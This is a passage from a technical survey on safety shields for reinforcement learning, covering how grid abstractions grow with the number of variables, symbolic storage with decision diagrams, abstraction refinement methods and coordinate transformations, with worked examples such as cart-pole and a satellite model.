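The interval-based shields avoided such failures, but in a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. The theorem is the main support for the guarantee, because the safety measurements are rough. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 10% risk, twice what the standard Pac-Man task permits, would complete all 15 without a violation about one time in five.

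That theorem assumes a given abstraction map that satisfies the equality condition, which a grid usually violates. On such a grid, even 20,000 samples from the middle of a cell may not show what happens at its edge.

### Sharing data between states

Estimating each pair separately takes many samples because nothing learned about one state carries over to its neighbours. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume a structure that allows such transfer. The user supplies a feature map φ, which turns a state x and an action u into d numbers. In a linear MDP, the probability of landing in any set A is a weighted sum of these numbers:

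P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u) · ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u) · ν_d(A).

The weights ν are unknown but the same for all states and actions, so a sample from one state also provides information about the others.

The method works backwards from the last step of an N-step horizon. At each step, it uses linear regression to estimate the probability of staying inside a region until the end. It then subtracts a confidence margin, which is larger where there is less data. If the margins are large enough, the result never overstates that probability.

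A continuous space has too many states to evaluate one by one, so the method treats each state like the nearest point on a lattice, a regular grid of points. To cover the resulting error, it subtracts a further d · L · δ at every step, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the features and δ is the largest distance from a state to its lattice point. These deductions accumulate over the horizon. Hashimoto and colleagues call using a single global constant conservative and suggest local estimates instead.

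The result is a region where, from every state, some policy can keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee covers only those N steps. The data used to find the region cannot also certify it, since the search may have chosen the region because errors made it look safe. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require a second, independent set of samples. When N is greater than one, the agent also cannot combine allowed actions freely, because each is safe only if suitable actions follow it.

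They tested the method on a modified version of MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, using a lattice of 6,000 points. With a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, the shield raised the number of training runs without any unsafe step from 9 to 30 out of 30, and the number in which the car reached the goal from 23 to 28. A simpler agent had the same gain in safety but reached the goal in 20 runs instead of 23, probably because the shield restricted the fast run-ups needed to climb the hill.

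These results do not confirm the formal guarantee. The implementation used a tuned parameter in place of the theoretical confidence margin. The car also moves deterministically, so the probability of landing in a given set jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state crosses a boundary. A weighted sum of continuous features cannot jump, so the linear assumption cannot hold exactly for this car. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the assumption as a compromise that keeps the computation tractable. They restrict the method to a finite set of actions and, for continuous systems, to few dimensions. They also acknowledge that the lattice is subject to state explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

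## How the number of abstract states grows

State explosion follows directly from the way engineers build a grid. If each of d variables has k intervals, every combination of intervals forms a cell, so the grid has k^d cells. For k = 100, the numbers are as follows:

| Variables | Example | Cells | Time at 1,000 cells per second | Storage at 2 bits per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | height and velocity of a ball | 10⁴ | 10 seconds | 2.5 kilobytes |
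| 4 | a cart balancing a pole | 10⁸ | 28 hours | 25 megabytes |
| 6 | position and velocity of a drone | 10¹² | 32 years | 250 gigabytes |
| 12 | the same drone with its orientation and rotation | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ years | 250 billion terabytes |

The assumed speed is roughly what Brorholt and colleagues achieved with their sampling method on a two-variable satellite model, which had 176,400 cells and took 2 minutes and 41 seconds. The times are underestimates for more than two variables, because sampling four points per dimension requires 16 simulations per cell and action with two variables and 4,096 with six. The storage column allows one bit for each of two actions.

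Halving the cell width in every dimension doubles k, so the number of cells grows from k^d to (2k)^d, an increase by a factor of 2^d. That factor is 4 for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve.

The specification automaton multiplies the count again. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a requirement about the current state alone, such as "no collision", needs an automaton with only one state besides the error state, so it adds almost no states. Timing rules add more. In the hot-water tank, the three-second rule turns 100 levels into 600 states, and a single model of five such tanks would have 600⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³ states.

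Other agents multiply the count too, since the model has to record where each of them is. A drone on a map of 20 × 20 squares has 400 possible positions. With a second drone, the model has 160,000 states, with a third 64 million, and with a fourth 25.6 billion. In general,

number of states = k^d × q × n₁ × n₂ × …,

where q is the number of states of the specification automaton and nᵢ is the number of states of the i-th other agent.

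### Transitions grow as well

The running time of the backward search depends on the number of transitions, which grows even faster than the number of cells. Suppose that the set of states reachable from a cell in one control period is a box L times as wide as the cell in every dimension. Along one dimension, an interval 1.5 cells wide can start near the end of one cell, cover the next and end in a third. In general, it touches at most ⌈L⌉ + 1 cells, where ⌈L⌉ is L rounded up to a whole number. In d dimensions, the box can therefore touch

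(⌈L⌉ + 1)^d cells.

For L = 1.5, a cell can have 9 successors with two variables and 3⁶ = 729 with six. A six-variable grid with k = 100 cells per variable and two actions could have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ transitions. A program doesn't need to list all 729 successors, because two opposite corners determine the box they form. But one lost cell among the 729 is enough to block the action.

Smaller cells can have more successors, because part of the box's width comes from disturbances, which stay the same size when the cells shrink. With the tank's valve open, the level rises by up to 2 litres a second, so the one-litre cell that begins at 93 has three successors, but the half-litre cell that begins there has five. Halving the cells' width doubles their number but more than triples the number of transitions, from about 300 to about 1,000.

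### Why coarser cells are no way out

An engineer might accept a conservative shield in exchange for a smaller grid, but beyond a certain cell width there is no shield. This happened in the tank example with cells 25 litres wide. Brorholt and colleagues found the same effect in cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a hinged pole.

The specification requires the pole to stay within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of vertical, and the controller chooses to push left or right every 0.02 seconds. The shield's model includes only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The backward search discards every cell on a 20 × 20 grid, but produces a usable shield in about half a second on a 30 × 30 grid.

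The coarse grid fails gradually. Brorholt and colleagues stopped the search after three rounds and found that the surviving cells roughly matched the shape of the correct shield. However, three rounds guarantee safety for only three steps, or 0.06 seconds, and each further round adds the imprecision of another step until no cell is left.

The equations of motion indicate how narrow the cells must be. When the pole is upright, one push changes its angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second within a control period. If a cell covers a wider range of velocities than that, a state near one end of the range can still be in it after the push. As with the tank's impossible jumps, a sound model on that grid must therefore include a run in which the controller keeps pushing against the fall, but the velocity never leaves its range and the pole tips over.

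This limit also depends on the control period. A controller that acts twice as often changes the velocity half as much each time, so it needs velocity cells half as wide. Faster control therefore makes the finite model larger, even though it is usually safer on the real machine.

Going from 20 to 30 intervals per dimension multiplies the number of cells by 2.25 for two variables and by about 130 for twelve. Thirty intervals is a modest requirement; the satellite model, which also has two variables, used 420 per dimension because its round obstacles do not fit a rectangular grid. Even at that resolution, the search excluded a large safe area around the central obstacle.

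Brorholt and colleagues conclude that a grid with one fixed cell size is often bound to fail. If any region needs small cells, a uniform grid must use them everywhere. Splitting only the cells that need it, or choosing coordinates that suit the motion, can considerably reduce the number of cells.

### Storing sets instead of lists

A program can represent a set of cells, such as the winning region, without listing them one by one. It can number the intervals of each variable in binary. If each variable has 128 intervals, each number takes seven bits, so a cell in a six-variable grid is a string of 42 bits. The set is then a function of these bits that returns yes if the cell is in the set and no otherwise.

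A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents such a function as a graph. Each node tests one bit and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "yes" or "no". The program merges identical parts of the graph and removes tests that don't affect the answer. For example, the set of all intervals numbered below 64 needs only one node, which tests the first bit.

A diagram needs at most 13 nodes to represent a seven-bit range with arbitrary limits. After each bit, the only cases that can still be undecided are those where the bits so far match the lower limit or the upper limit. A box in six dimensions combines six such ranges, so it takes at most 78 nodes, even if it contains trillions of cells. The backward search can work on the diagrams directly and find all predecessors of a set at once. Its running time then depends on the size of the diagrams instead of the number of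 cells.

How well this works depends partly on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. For example, suppose two vehicles share one track, each with a seven-bit position, and the diagram represents the states in which they occupy the same cell. If it alternates between the two positions, comparing one pair of bits at a time, it has 21 nodes. If it tests all the bits of one position first, it needs a separate branch for every value of that position and has 381 nodes. With 20-bit positions, the first order gives 60 nodes and the second more than three million. Finding a good order is a hard problem, and for some functions, including multiplication, no order keeps the diagram small.

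The shape of the set matters as well. Brorholt and colleagues converted their finished shields into decision trees, which compare a variable with a limit at each node, and then reduced the trees further:

| Model | Cells | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 940 |
| Satellite | 176,400 | 4,913 |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 99 |

The ball's shield has about three times as many cells as the satellite's but needs a fifth as many tree nodes. Most of a tree's nodes represent the boundaries between regions with different allowed actions, and the satellite has several round obstacles, each with a curved tail of unsafe states behind it.

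Boundaries also limit what such a tree can save in higher dimensions. With k intervals per variable, a curved boundary crosses roughly k of the k² cells in a two-variable grid and roughly k^(d−1) of the k^d cells in a d-variable grid. With six variables and k = 100, the boundary still crosses about 10¹⁰ cells. These trees also save no time during synthesis, because Brorholt and colleagues built them from tables they had already computed.

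Diagrams that are small enough to compute may still be too large to deploy. Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018) examined controllers from the synthesis tools PESSOA, SCOTS and CoSyMA, which all store controllers as BDDs. They found the BDDs too large for embedded platforms and attributed this to keeping several valid inputs for each state. A controller can keep one input and discard the rest, but a shield should keep them all because the agent is supposed to choose among all the safe actions.

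Probabilistic shields are harder to compress than classical ones. A classical shield stores only whether each action is allowed, so large regions of states have the same values and the program can merge them. A probabilistic shield stores the risk of each action, so the program can't merge two neighbouring states with risks of 1.31% and 1.32%. Rounding the risks up would allow more merging but make the shield more conservative.

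### Sizes reached in practice

The largest figure is still the billions of states that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentioned in 2025, citing a 2020 paper by Jansen and colleagues. The figure describes the environment, which can be much larger than any model that a program solves in one piece, such as the million-state Pac-Man fragments of 2018.

If the abstract states are cells of a grid, a billion states allow 1,000 intervals per dimension for three variables, about 178 for four, about 32 for six and only five for twelve.

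Tools for probabilistic shields still rely largely on explicit lists of states. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that all shield computations in their tool Tempest, the basis of their Python library, use explicit-state models, and that this restricts shielding to small state spaces. The user describes the model in a short text, but Tempest expands it into individual states before solving it. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods. Their demonstrations use small grid worlds, and they report neither model sizes nor synthesis times.

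For continuous systems, symbolic storage has been common for longer. *SCOTS*, a tool by Rungger and Zamani, takes a differential equation and grid parameters, bounds the successors of each cell with a Lipschitz-type estimate, and produces a finite model linked to the real system by a feedback refinement relation. A later tool, *MASCOT*, adds grids of several cell sizes and computes the finer ones only where it needs them.

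These techniques have not removed the dimension limit. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) noted that automatic abstraction tools such as TuLiP often took hours even for simple systems with four variables. They put the limit at about five variables for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe set by solving a differential equation, usually on a grid. Both figures date from 2019, but the case studies that Brorholt and colleagues published in 2024 still used grids over only two variables.

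### Are finite abstractions practical?

Zhu and colleagues concluded from this that the finite abstractions classical shields require are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. Their method uses a formula that covers infinitely many states at once, and they report shields for systems with up to 18 variables.

Alshiekh and colleagues had argued two years earlier that the computation needed for their shield depends on the specification and a very abstract version of the system, rather than on the full size of the environment. Parts of the state that have no bearing on safety do not affect the amount of computation.

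In one experiment, a simulated car learns to drive around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. A grid with one cell per pixel and one heading per 7.5 degrees would have about 11 million cells. Instead, the shield's only input is whether the car is within 60 pixels of a wall and on which side. Synthesis took two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed in training.

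Such a coarse signal can work because the car turns quickly. It can turn 90 degrees in twelve steps while moving only about 23 pixels closer to a wall ahead, so a warning at 60 pixels leaves more than enough room. This calculation covers only a single straight wall. A soundness proof would also have to cover corners and every possible approach, and the number of abstract states does not measure how hard that is.

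The two claims are compatible because Zhu and colleagues address how finely a model must represent the relevant variables, while Alshiekh and colleagues address the irrelevant ones. Which claim applies to a given system depends first on how many variables can influence a violation. To count them, an engineer can start with the variables named in the specification, add every variable that affects how those change, and repeat until there are none left to add.

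Cart-pole shows how much the safety specification can affect the number of cells. Brorholt and colleagues restrict only the pole's angle. The angle depends on the angular velocity, which depends on the angle, itself and the push. Neither depends on the cart's position or speed, so the grid needs only two variables and has 900 cells. Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of system but also forbid the cart to move more than 0.3 metres from its starting point. The grid must then include the cart's position and speed, and with 30 intervals for each variable it grows to 810,000 cells. Processing these cells at 1,000 per second would take about a quarter of an hour, or longer if each cell needed more simulations.

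A grid might therefore still be practical for many of the systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. Twelve of their 15 benchmarks have at most four variables, and their experiments do not include a comparison with a finite-abstraction tool. Their case against grids is much stronger for the other three, which have 8, 16 and 18 variables. The 16-variable benchmark is a line of eight cars that must keep safe distances from one another, so every car is relevant. A grid of a billion cells would allow fewer than four intervals per variable. A grid would be feasible only if the engineer could split the line into smaller groups and prove each group safe separately.

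After identifying the relevant variables, the engineer has to decide how wide the cells can be. A cell can be no wider than the change one action makes within a control period, as with the pole's angular velocity, and trial runs on small parts of the system can show whether cells need to be narrower. The engineer then multiplies the numbers of intervals by the numbers of states of the automaton and the other agents, and compares the total with the million or billion states that existing tools can handle.

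For a drone, the number of abstract states depends on what the actions are. If the agent controls the rotors directly, the position depends on the velocity, the velocity on the orientation, and the orientation on the rotation, so all twelve variables are relevant. Dividing each into thirty intervals would give 5 × 10¹⁷ cells. If the agent only chooses the next square on a map, as in the delivery example, a few hundred states may be enough. But this smaller model only includes transitions to the chosen square and to squares the wind could push the drone into, so it is missing a transition if the drone can end up anywhere else under the flight controller.

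## Refining an abstraction that is too coarse

Refinement methods start with a few large cells, solve the safety game on them, and split only the cells whose size affects the result.

### An example with one variable

Consider a system whose state x is a number from 0 up to but not including 8, written [0, 8). States below 6 are safe. The agent has two actions, and a disturbance w can take any value from 0 to 2.5:

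- Action A leads to x/2 + w.
- Action B leads to x/2 + 2 + w.

An engineer starts with two cells, [0, 4) and [4, 8). The cell [4, 8) contains unsafe states, so it counts as unsafe. From [0, 4), action A can lead to any state from 0 up to 4.5, and B to any state from 2 up to 6.5. Both ranges overlap [4, 8), so the backward search also removes [0, 4), leaving no safe cells.

Cutting [4, 8) at 6 changes the result. Action A now leads from [0, 4) to states below 4.5, and from [4, 6) to states between 2 and 5.5. All of these are safe, so the winning region is [0, 6). The shield still blocks B everywhere, because B can lead from [0, 4) to 6 or above.

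A second cut, at 3, separates the states where B is safe. From any state below 3, B leads to a state below 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.

| Cells | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| [0, 4), [4, 8) | none |
| [0, 4), [4, 6), [6, 8) | A in [0, 6) |
| [0, 3), [3, 4), [4, 6), [6, 8) | A in [0, 6), B in [0, 3) |

Cutting at 6 allows a shield to exist, and cutting at 3 makes it more permissive. More cuts cannot improve it, because the disturbance really can push B to 6 or beyond from 3 upwards. A uniform grid would need eight cells to have boundaries at both 3 and 6.

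### Testing the environment's strategy

An engineer can work out by hand where to split the abstract states of a one-dimensional system. For larger systems, an algorithm can find the splits by examining why the agent lost the game on the coarse abstraction.

The idea comes from program verification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, check a program on an abstract model and look for a run that violates the specification. If the real program has no such run, the counterexample is spurious, and they use it to decide where the model needs more detail. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003), in *Counterexample-guided Control*, extend this method to games. For a safety game, it works as follows:

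1. Solve the game on the current cells. If the agent wins, stop, because its strategy also works in the concrete system.
2. If the agent loses, take the environment's winning strategy as the counterexample.
3. Test whether the environment could carry out this strategy in the concrete system. If so, stop, because the agent really cannot stay safe from every initial state.
4. Otherwise, split the cells that made the strategy possible and return to step 1.

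In verification, a counterexample is a single run, but one bad run is not enough in a game because the agent might have avoided it by choosing another action. In the example, B can take the system from 3.5 to 6.25, but an agent at 3.5 can choose A instead. A counterexample in a game must therefore be a strategy for the environment that specifies a response to every action the agent could choose at each step. This strategy forms a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice.

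Testing each path separately can miss a spurious strategy. Suppose a drone can fly only west or east, and one cell covers the whole gap between two buildings. Flying west may cause a crash from the western half of the cell, and flying east may cause one from the eastern half. The agent loses the coarse game because neither action is safe throughout the cell. Both crashes are real, so testing the paths individually would confirm each one. But the environment cannot defeat both actions from any single position, so its strategy as a whole is spurious. Splitting the cell down the middle gives the agent a safe action in each half.

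*Summary*, a seminar handout on the algorithm (Dahrendorf, 2008), describes a test for spurious counterexamples. The test starts at the leaves of the tree and works back to the root. At each node where the agent moves, it keeps a concrete state only if the environment can respond to every available action by moving to a state kept one level below. The counterexample is genuine if any state remains at the root.

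In the example, the tree has [0, 4) at its root and [4, 8) as the environment's response to both actions. Within [4, 8), only states from 6 upwards are unsafe. Action A reaches 6 or more only from states of at least 7, since 7/2 + 2.5 = 6, and action B only from states of at least 3. No state in [0, 4) meets both conditions, so the counterexample is spurious. The algorithm then splits the cells in the tree according to the states it kept, which cuts [4, 8) at 6.

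The example relaxes the algorithm's requirement that every cell be wholly safe or wholly unsafe from the start. Under that requirement, the initial cells would be [0, 6) and [6, 8), and the agent would win at once because A always leads from [0, 6) to a state below 5.5.

The trees can be large. With two actions per state, the tree for a strategy that takes ten steps to defeat the agent can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Each test also requires information about the concrete dynamics. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking* (2003) notes that for systems with both continuous motion and discrete jumps, analysing a counterexample requires computing sets of reachable continuous states. So refinement repeats some of the demanding computations used to build the model, but only for the cells in the tree.

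*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) extends the method to games with random moves, where the agent wants to secure a certain average or discounted reward. In one example, the agent can secure an average reward of 0.7, but on a coarse model the opponent can hold it to 0.15. The algorithm splits cells that merge states with different transitions or rewards. It never merges the states where chance decides the next move, so it does not reduce their number.

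### Optimistic and pessimistic winning regions

A sound abstraction can prove that the agent wins, but losing on it proves nothing. de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, describe abstractions that can prove a win for either player, with "unknown" as a third possible result. Neis (2008), in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, summarizes an algorithm by Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy that refines only the unknown part. It computes two winning regions:

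- The pessimistic region is the usual one. A cell belongs to it only if the agent can stay safe from every state in the cell.
- The optimistic region keeps a cell as long as at least one of its states allows the agent to stay among the states of the optimistic region for another step.

The agent wins from every cell in the pessimistic region and loses from every cell outside the optimistic region. The remaining cells are undecided, and only these need further splitting. The algorithm picks an undecided cell that contains some states from which the environment can force the system into a lost cell. It separates those states from the rest of the cell and solves the game again.

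This method can also prove that no shield exists. Suppose that action A in the example fails, so that only B remains, and start with the cells [0, 6) and [6, 8). The pessimistic region is empty because B can lead from [0, 6) to an unsafe state. The optimistic region still contains [0, 6) because B is safe for one step from states below 3. The algorithm therefore cuts [0, 6) at 3. From every state in [3, 6), the disturbance can push the system to 6 or above, so the algorithm removes that cell from the optimistic region. From every state in [0, 3), the disturbance can push the system to at least 4.5, which lies in a removed cell, so the algorithm removes [0, 3) as well. The optimistic region is empty after one cut, which proves that the agent cannot stay safe from any state.

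No amount of splitting could have produced a shield for this system. An engineer who ran only the pessimistic search would get an empty region on every grid and might keep trying finer ones. The optimistic search shows that the actions, the disturbance or the specification must change instead.

Neis reports that three-valued refinement never needs a finer abstraction than counterexample-guided refinement to prove the same property, and that a coarser one is sometimes enough. The counterexample-guided method can need a finer abstraction because it records transitions between pairs of cells to save space. If some states of a cell can reach only the winning cell C and the others only the winning cell D, the agent can win from all of them. But no single cell is reachable from every state in the original cell, so the method may record no winning move and split the cell unnecessarily.

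The same approach works for models with many yes-or-no variables. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes a solver that starts with only the variables that directly determine whether an error occurs. Its pessimistic computation lets the environment choose the values of all missing variables anew at every step, while its optimistic one lets the agent benefit from any favourable values. The solver then adds variables that settle undecided states next to the pessimistic region. According to the report, this usually reveals many more winning states than the ones that prompted the refinement.

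For continuous systems with random disturbances, *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) splits undecided cells in two ways. Positive refinement looks for parts of a cell where the agent can win, and negative refinement looks for parts where it loses with a nonzero probability. The cells are polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as polygons), and linear dynamics turn polytopes into polytopes, so a program can compute the cuts directly.

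### Refining for permissiveness

These algorithms stop once they determine whether the agent can win, but a shield should also allow as many safe actions as possible. After the cut at 6, the optimistic and pessimistic regions of the example are both [0, 6), so three-valued refinement has no undecided cells left. Yet the shield still blocks B in states where B is safe.

The counterexample-guided method finds the cut at 3 by accident. As Dahrendorf describes it, the method also splits the root of the tree, separating the states where the environment can defeat a particular action from those where it can't. For B, that boundary is at 3. But an engineer who started with [0, 6) and [6, 8) would never get this cut, because the agent would win at once with A, leaving no counterexample to examine.

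To make a shield more permissive, an algorithm can apply the three-valued idea to cell-action pairs. A blocked action is undecided if it is safe from some states in the cell but not from others. Splitting the cell between these two groups of states lets the shield allow the action where it is safe. There can be many such pairs, so an engineer might refine only where the shield often overrides the agent.

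Methods that refine an abstraction to improve rewards do not provide this. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, starts training on a coarse model and moves to a finer one as soon as the remaining learning error is about as small as the error caused by the abstraction. He proves that the error in the estimated rewards is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

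where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. This bound concerns total reward and does not guarantee safety. The model also averages the transitions of the states in a group. If one state in a hundred leads straight to disaster and all have equal weight, the model gives the group a risk of 1%. A classical shield would have to block the action for the whole group.

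### Grids with several cell sizes

An algorithm can place a cut exactly only by working backwards from lost states to the states that can lead to them. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) warns that solving differential equations backwards in time can cause large numerical errors. Its method computes transitions only forwards and chooses cells from a fixed set of grids, called layers. Cell width and control period both double from each layer to the next coarser one. The longer period gives the state more time to leave a wide cell, so fewer cells have transitions to themselves.

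Because the control periods differ, a single game cannot combine the transitions of all layers. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, instead switch layers during the backward search. Each round has three steps:

1. On the coarsest layer, find the cells from which the agent can avoid unsafe states for one control period.
2. Re-examine the remaining area on the next finer layer, and continue down to the finest one. Compute transitions on each layer only for the cells under examination.
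3. Discard the states that no layer could save, and treat them as unsafe in the next round.

The search ends when a round discards nothing. The method is "lazy" because it never computes fine transitions where coarse cells are enough.

An earlier algorithm by the same group finished the search on each layer before moving to a finer one, so it kept a coarse cell only if the agent could stay safe using coarse cells alone. The newer algorithm also keeps a coarse cell if it leads to a safe fine cell. On a system that circles among obstacles, this change allowed coarse cells to cover almost the whole winning region and halved the running time.

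Hsu and colleagues also tested a voltage converter with two variables. Their settings give 800 × 800 = 640,000 cells in the finest layer and 25 × 25 = 625 in the coarsest of six layers. The two coarsest layers covered most of the safe set. With several layers, the lazy method was significantly faster than both the earlier algorithm and SCOTS, which uses a single grid, but with one layer its overhead made it slightly slower than SCOTS. Adding layers eventually stopped helping because the eighth layer and beyond were too coarse to produce any winning cells.

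Antoine Girard and colleagues had already used grids of several sizes, but for a narrower class of systems. Hsu and colleagues explain that these systems have finite models in which each action has only one outcome, so a program can search forwards from the initial state. It is not known how such a search could handle disturbances while storing sets of cells symbolically, for example as decision diagrams.

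The lazy method's winning region is proven to be at least as large as the one a search on the finest grid alone would find. This guarantee does not extend to actions. If one action keeps a coarse cell safe, the method does not examine that cell on finer layers, where other actions might also be safe. One safe action per state is enough for a controller, but missing the others can make a shield unnecessarily restrictive. A shield could recover some of these actions at runtime by computing where an action leads from the current state and checking that all outcomes lie in the winning region.

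The longer control periods also affect a shield. In the converter experiment, the period is 0.0625 time units on the finest layer and 2 on the sixth, so an agent that follows the sixth layer has to hold each action 32 times as long. The safety margin that covers the time between control instants also has to grow with the longest period in use.

### Limits of refinement

Refinement always terminates on a finite system, because there are only finitely many states to separate. Neis adds that it also terminates for timed games, whose continuous variables are clocks. But *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) points out that it may run forever on systems with infinitely many bisimulation classes, which are groups of states with equivalent behaviour.

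For example, suppose that states lie in [0, 2), that states from 1 upwards are unsafe, and that the only action doubles the state. Every state except 0 eventually becomes unsafe. An algorithm that looks for the exact winning region first cuts off the states from 1/2 to 1, which become unsafe after one step, then those from 1/4 to 1/2, which take two steps, and so on. After n cuts, the cell [0, 1/2ⁿ) is still undecided because it contains both 0, which stays safe, and states that eventually become unsafe.

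An engineer can ensure that refinement ends by setting a minimum cell width and treating any cell still undecided at that width as lost. The shield remains sound because the pessimistic region is sound after every cut. The fixed finest layer of a multi-layered grid also ends refinement, but the result is complete only relative to that layer.

Even when refinement ends, the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. If there are two variables, a cell on the sixth layer replaces 32² = 1,024 of the finest cells, and if there are six, it replaces about a billion, so coarse cells can greatly reduce the computation far from danger. But the boundary of the winning region usually needs fine cells along its whole length. With six variables and 100 intervals for each, the boundary has roughly 10¹⁰ cells. Processing them at 1,000 per second would take about four months,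 compared with 32 years for the full grid, but each added variable would multiply the time by about 100. In the worst case, every region needs the finest cells, and refinement computes the full grid as well as all the coarser attempts.

Brorholt and colleagues argue that refining a grid quickly becomes infeasible. Their oscillator turns by 1.2 radians around a disc-shaped obstacle in each control period. No finite grid of rectangles can work at that period, although they suggest that a finer grid could.

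To see why, suppose that the backward search has stopped and that the lost cells around the obstacle do not reach the edge of the grid. An area made of rectangles reaches its greatest distance from the origin only at corners. The states that move into the lost area next to one of these farthest corners lie next to a point at the same distance from the origin, 1.2 radians back along the circle. Those states must also be lost, so that point is another farthest corner. Repeating the argument gives a new corner each time, because no number of 1.2-radian turns adds up to a whole number of full circles. But finitely many rectangles have only finitely many corners, so the search cannot stop before the lost cells reach the edge of the grid.

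The lost area therefore grows until it reaches the edge of the grid, although every state outside the obstacle is safe. With cells of another shape, two would be enough, one covering the disc and one covering everything outside it.

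## Removing variables, changing coordinates and splitting the system

Refinement places a grid's cells more efficiently. An engineer can also shrink the model before drawing a grid by leaving out variables, choosing coordinates that suit the motion, or splitting the system into parts and computing a shield for each.

### Leaving variables out

Suppose the state of a system consists of x, which the engineer keeps, and y, which the engineer drops. The smaller model is sound if it allows for every value that y could have:

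- x has a transition to x′ under action a if the system can move from x to x′ for at least one value of y.
- x counts as safe only if it is safe for every value of y.

These are the conditions for cells again, on a grid where every cell spans the whole range of y.

Dropping y loses nothing if y affects neither the specification nor the next value of x, as with the cart's position and speed in cart-pole. Brorholt and colleagues leave the cart to the learning agent, which receives a penalty whenever the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from its starting point.

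Their equations contain no friction. If friction opposed the cart's motion with up to 1 newton, the cart's direction would affect the pole. The engineer could still remove the cart's speed from the state by treating the net force of a 10-newton push as anything between 9 and 11 newtons. One push would then change the angular velocity of an upright pole by 0.26 to 0.32 radians per second, instead of exactly 0.29. The shield would remain sound and become slightly more conservative.

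Removing some other variables leaves no safe states in the model. For example, a car that drives towards a wall at up to 30 m/s, brakes at 10 m/s² and makes one decision per second can always stop within 45 metres. A model without speed must allow for a car at any distance moving at 30 m/s, which would cover 25 metres in the next second even while braking. The backward search discards all positions within 25 metres of the wall, then all within 50, and continues until none are left, because the model does not track how much the car has already slowed.

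The largest reductions come from removing variables that affect only the reward. Jansen and colleagues describe an environment as a graph on which an agent and several adversaries move. Some edges have a token that earns a reward once and then disappears, such as a passenger waiting for a taxi or a dot in Pac-Man. Each token doubles the number of states in the full model, so 34 tokens multiply it by 2³⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰. The shield's model omits all the tokens. In the experiments, the shield's models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models, although they still grow exponentially with the number of adversaries.

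The shield also depends on a model of how the adversaries behave. Jansen and colleagues observe adversaries in small environments and count how often they take each edge. To reduce the data needed, they assume that an adversary behaves the same way whenever the agent is in the same zone relative to it, such as nearby and to the north. An edge that no adversary took during the observations gets an estimated probability of zero, so the model may lack a real transition. Jansen and colleagues mention the softmax function as an alternative that would give every edge a positive probability.

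Leaving variables out no longer helps when safety depends on nearly all of them. If the taxi must also never run out of fuel, its model has to include the fuel level and the locations of the filling stations. For a line of cars that must not collide, the model has to include every car's speed and every distance between cars.

### Changing coordinates

A rectangular grid works well if the system's motion and the boundaries of the unsafe areas are parallel to the axes. For other systems, Brorholt and colleagues apply a rectangular grid to transformed coordinates.

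The simplest case is their oscillator, for which the search marks every unit cell unsafe in the original coordinates. In polar coordinates, the state consists of the distance r from the origin and an angle θ, and the motion changes only θ. The search first marks the cells that overlap the disc-shaped obstacle, which fill the rows with the smallest values of r. Cells in any other row have transitions only to cells in the same row, so the second round adds no cells and the first marking is final. The only safe states lost are those in a row that the edge of the disc passes through, because the search discards that whole row. Because the angle affects neither r nor safety, the engineer could drop it, which leaves one variable and two cells.

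This depends on r staying exactly constant. A program that rounds its bounds outwards would make each row's successors overlap the row below, and the search would again discard one row after another. The engineer would have to prevent this by specifying that r does not change.

A program can build the transformed model without new equations of motion. For each cell and action, it takes three steps:

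1. Convert the cell back into the original coordinates.
2. Compute the successors there, using the original dynamics.
3. Convert the successors into the new coordinates and record every cell they overlap.

At runtime, the shield converts the current state and looks up its cell. The agent can go on learning in the original coordinates.

Soundness carries over because the new grid also divides the original state space into cells without gaps or overlaps. The oscillator's cells are segments of rings in the original coordinates, but the soundness proof does not require rectangular cells, so it still applies.

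Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The last column of the table gives the size of the finished shield as a decision tree.

| Model | New coordinates | Cells | Synthesis time | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle and radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
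| Cart-pole | angle and shifted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s | 99 → 32 |

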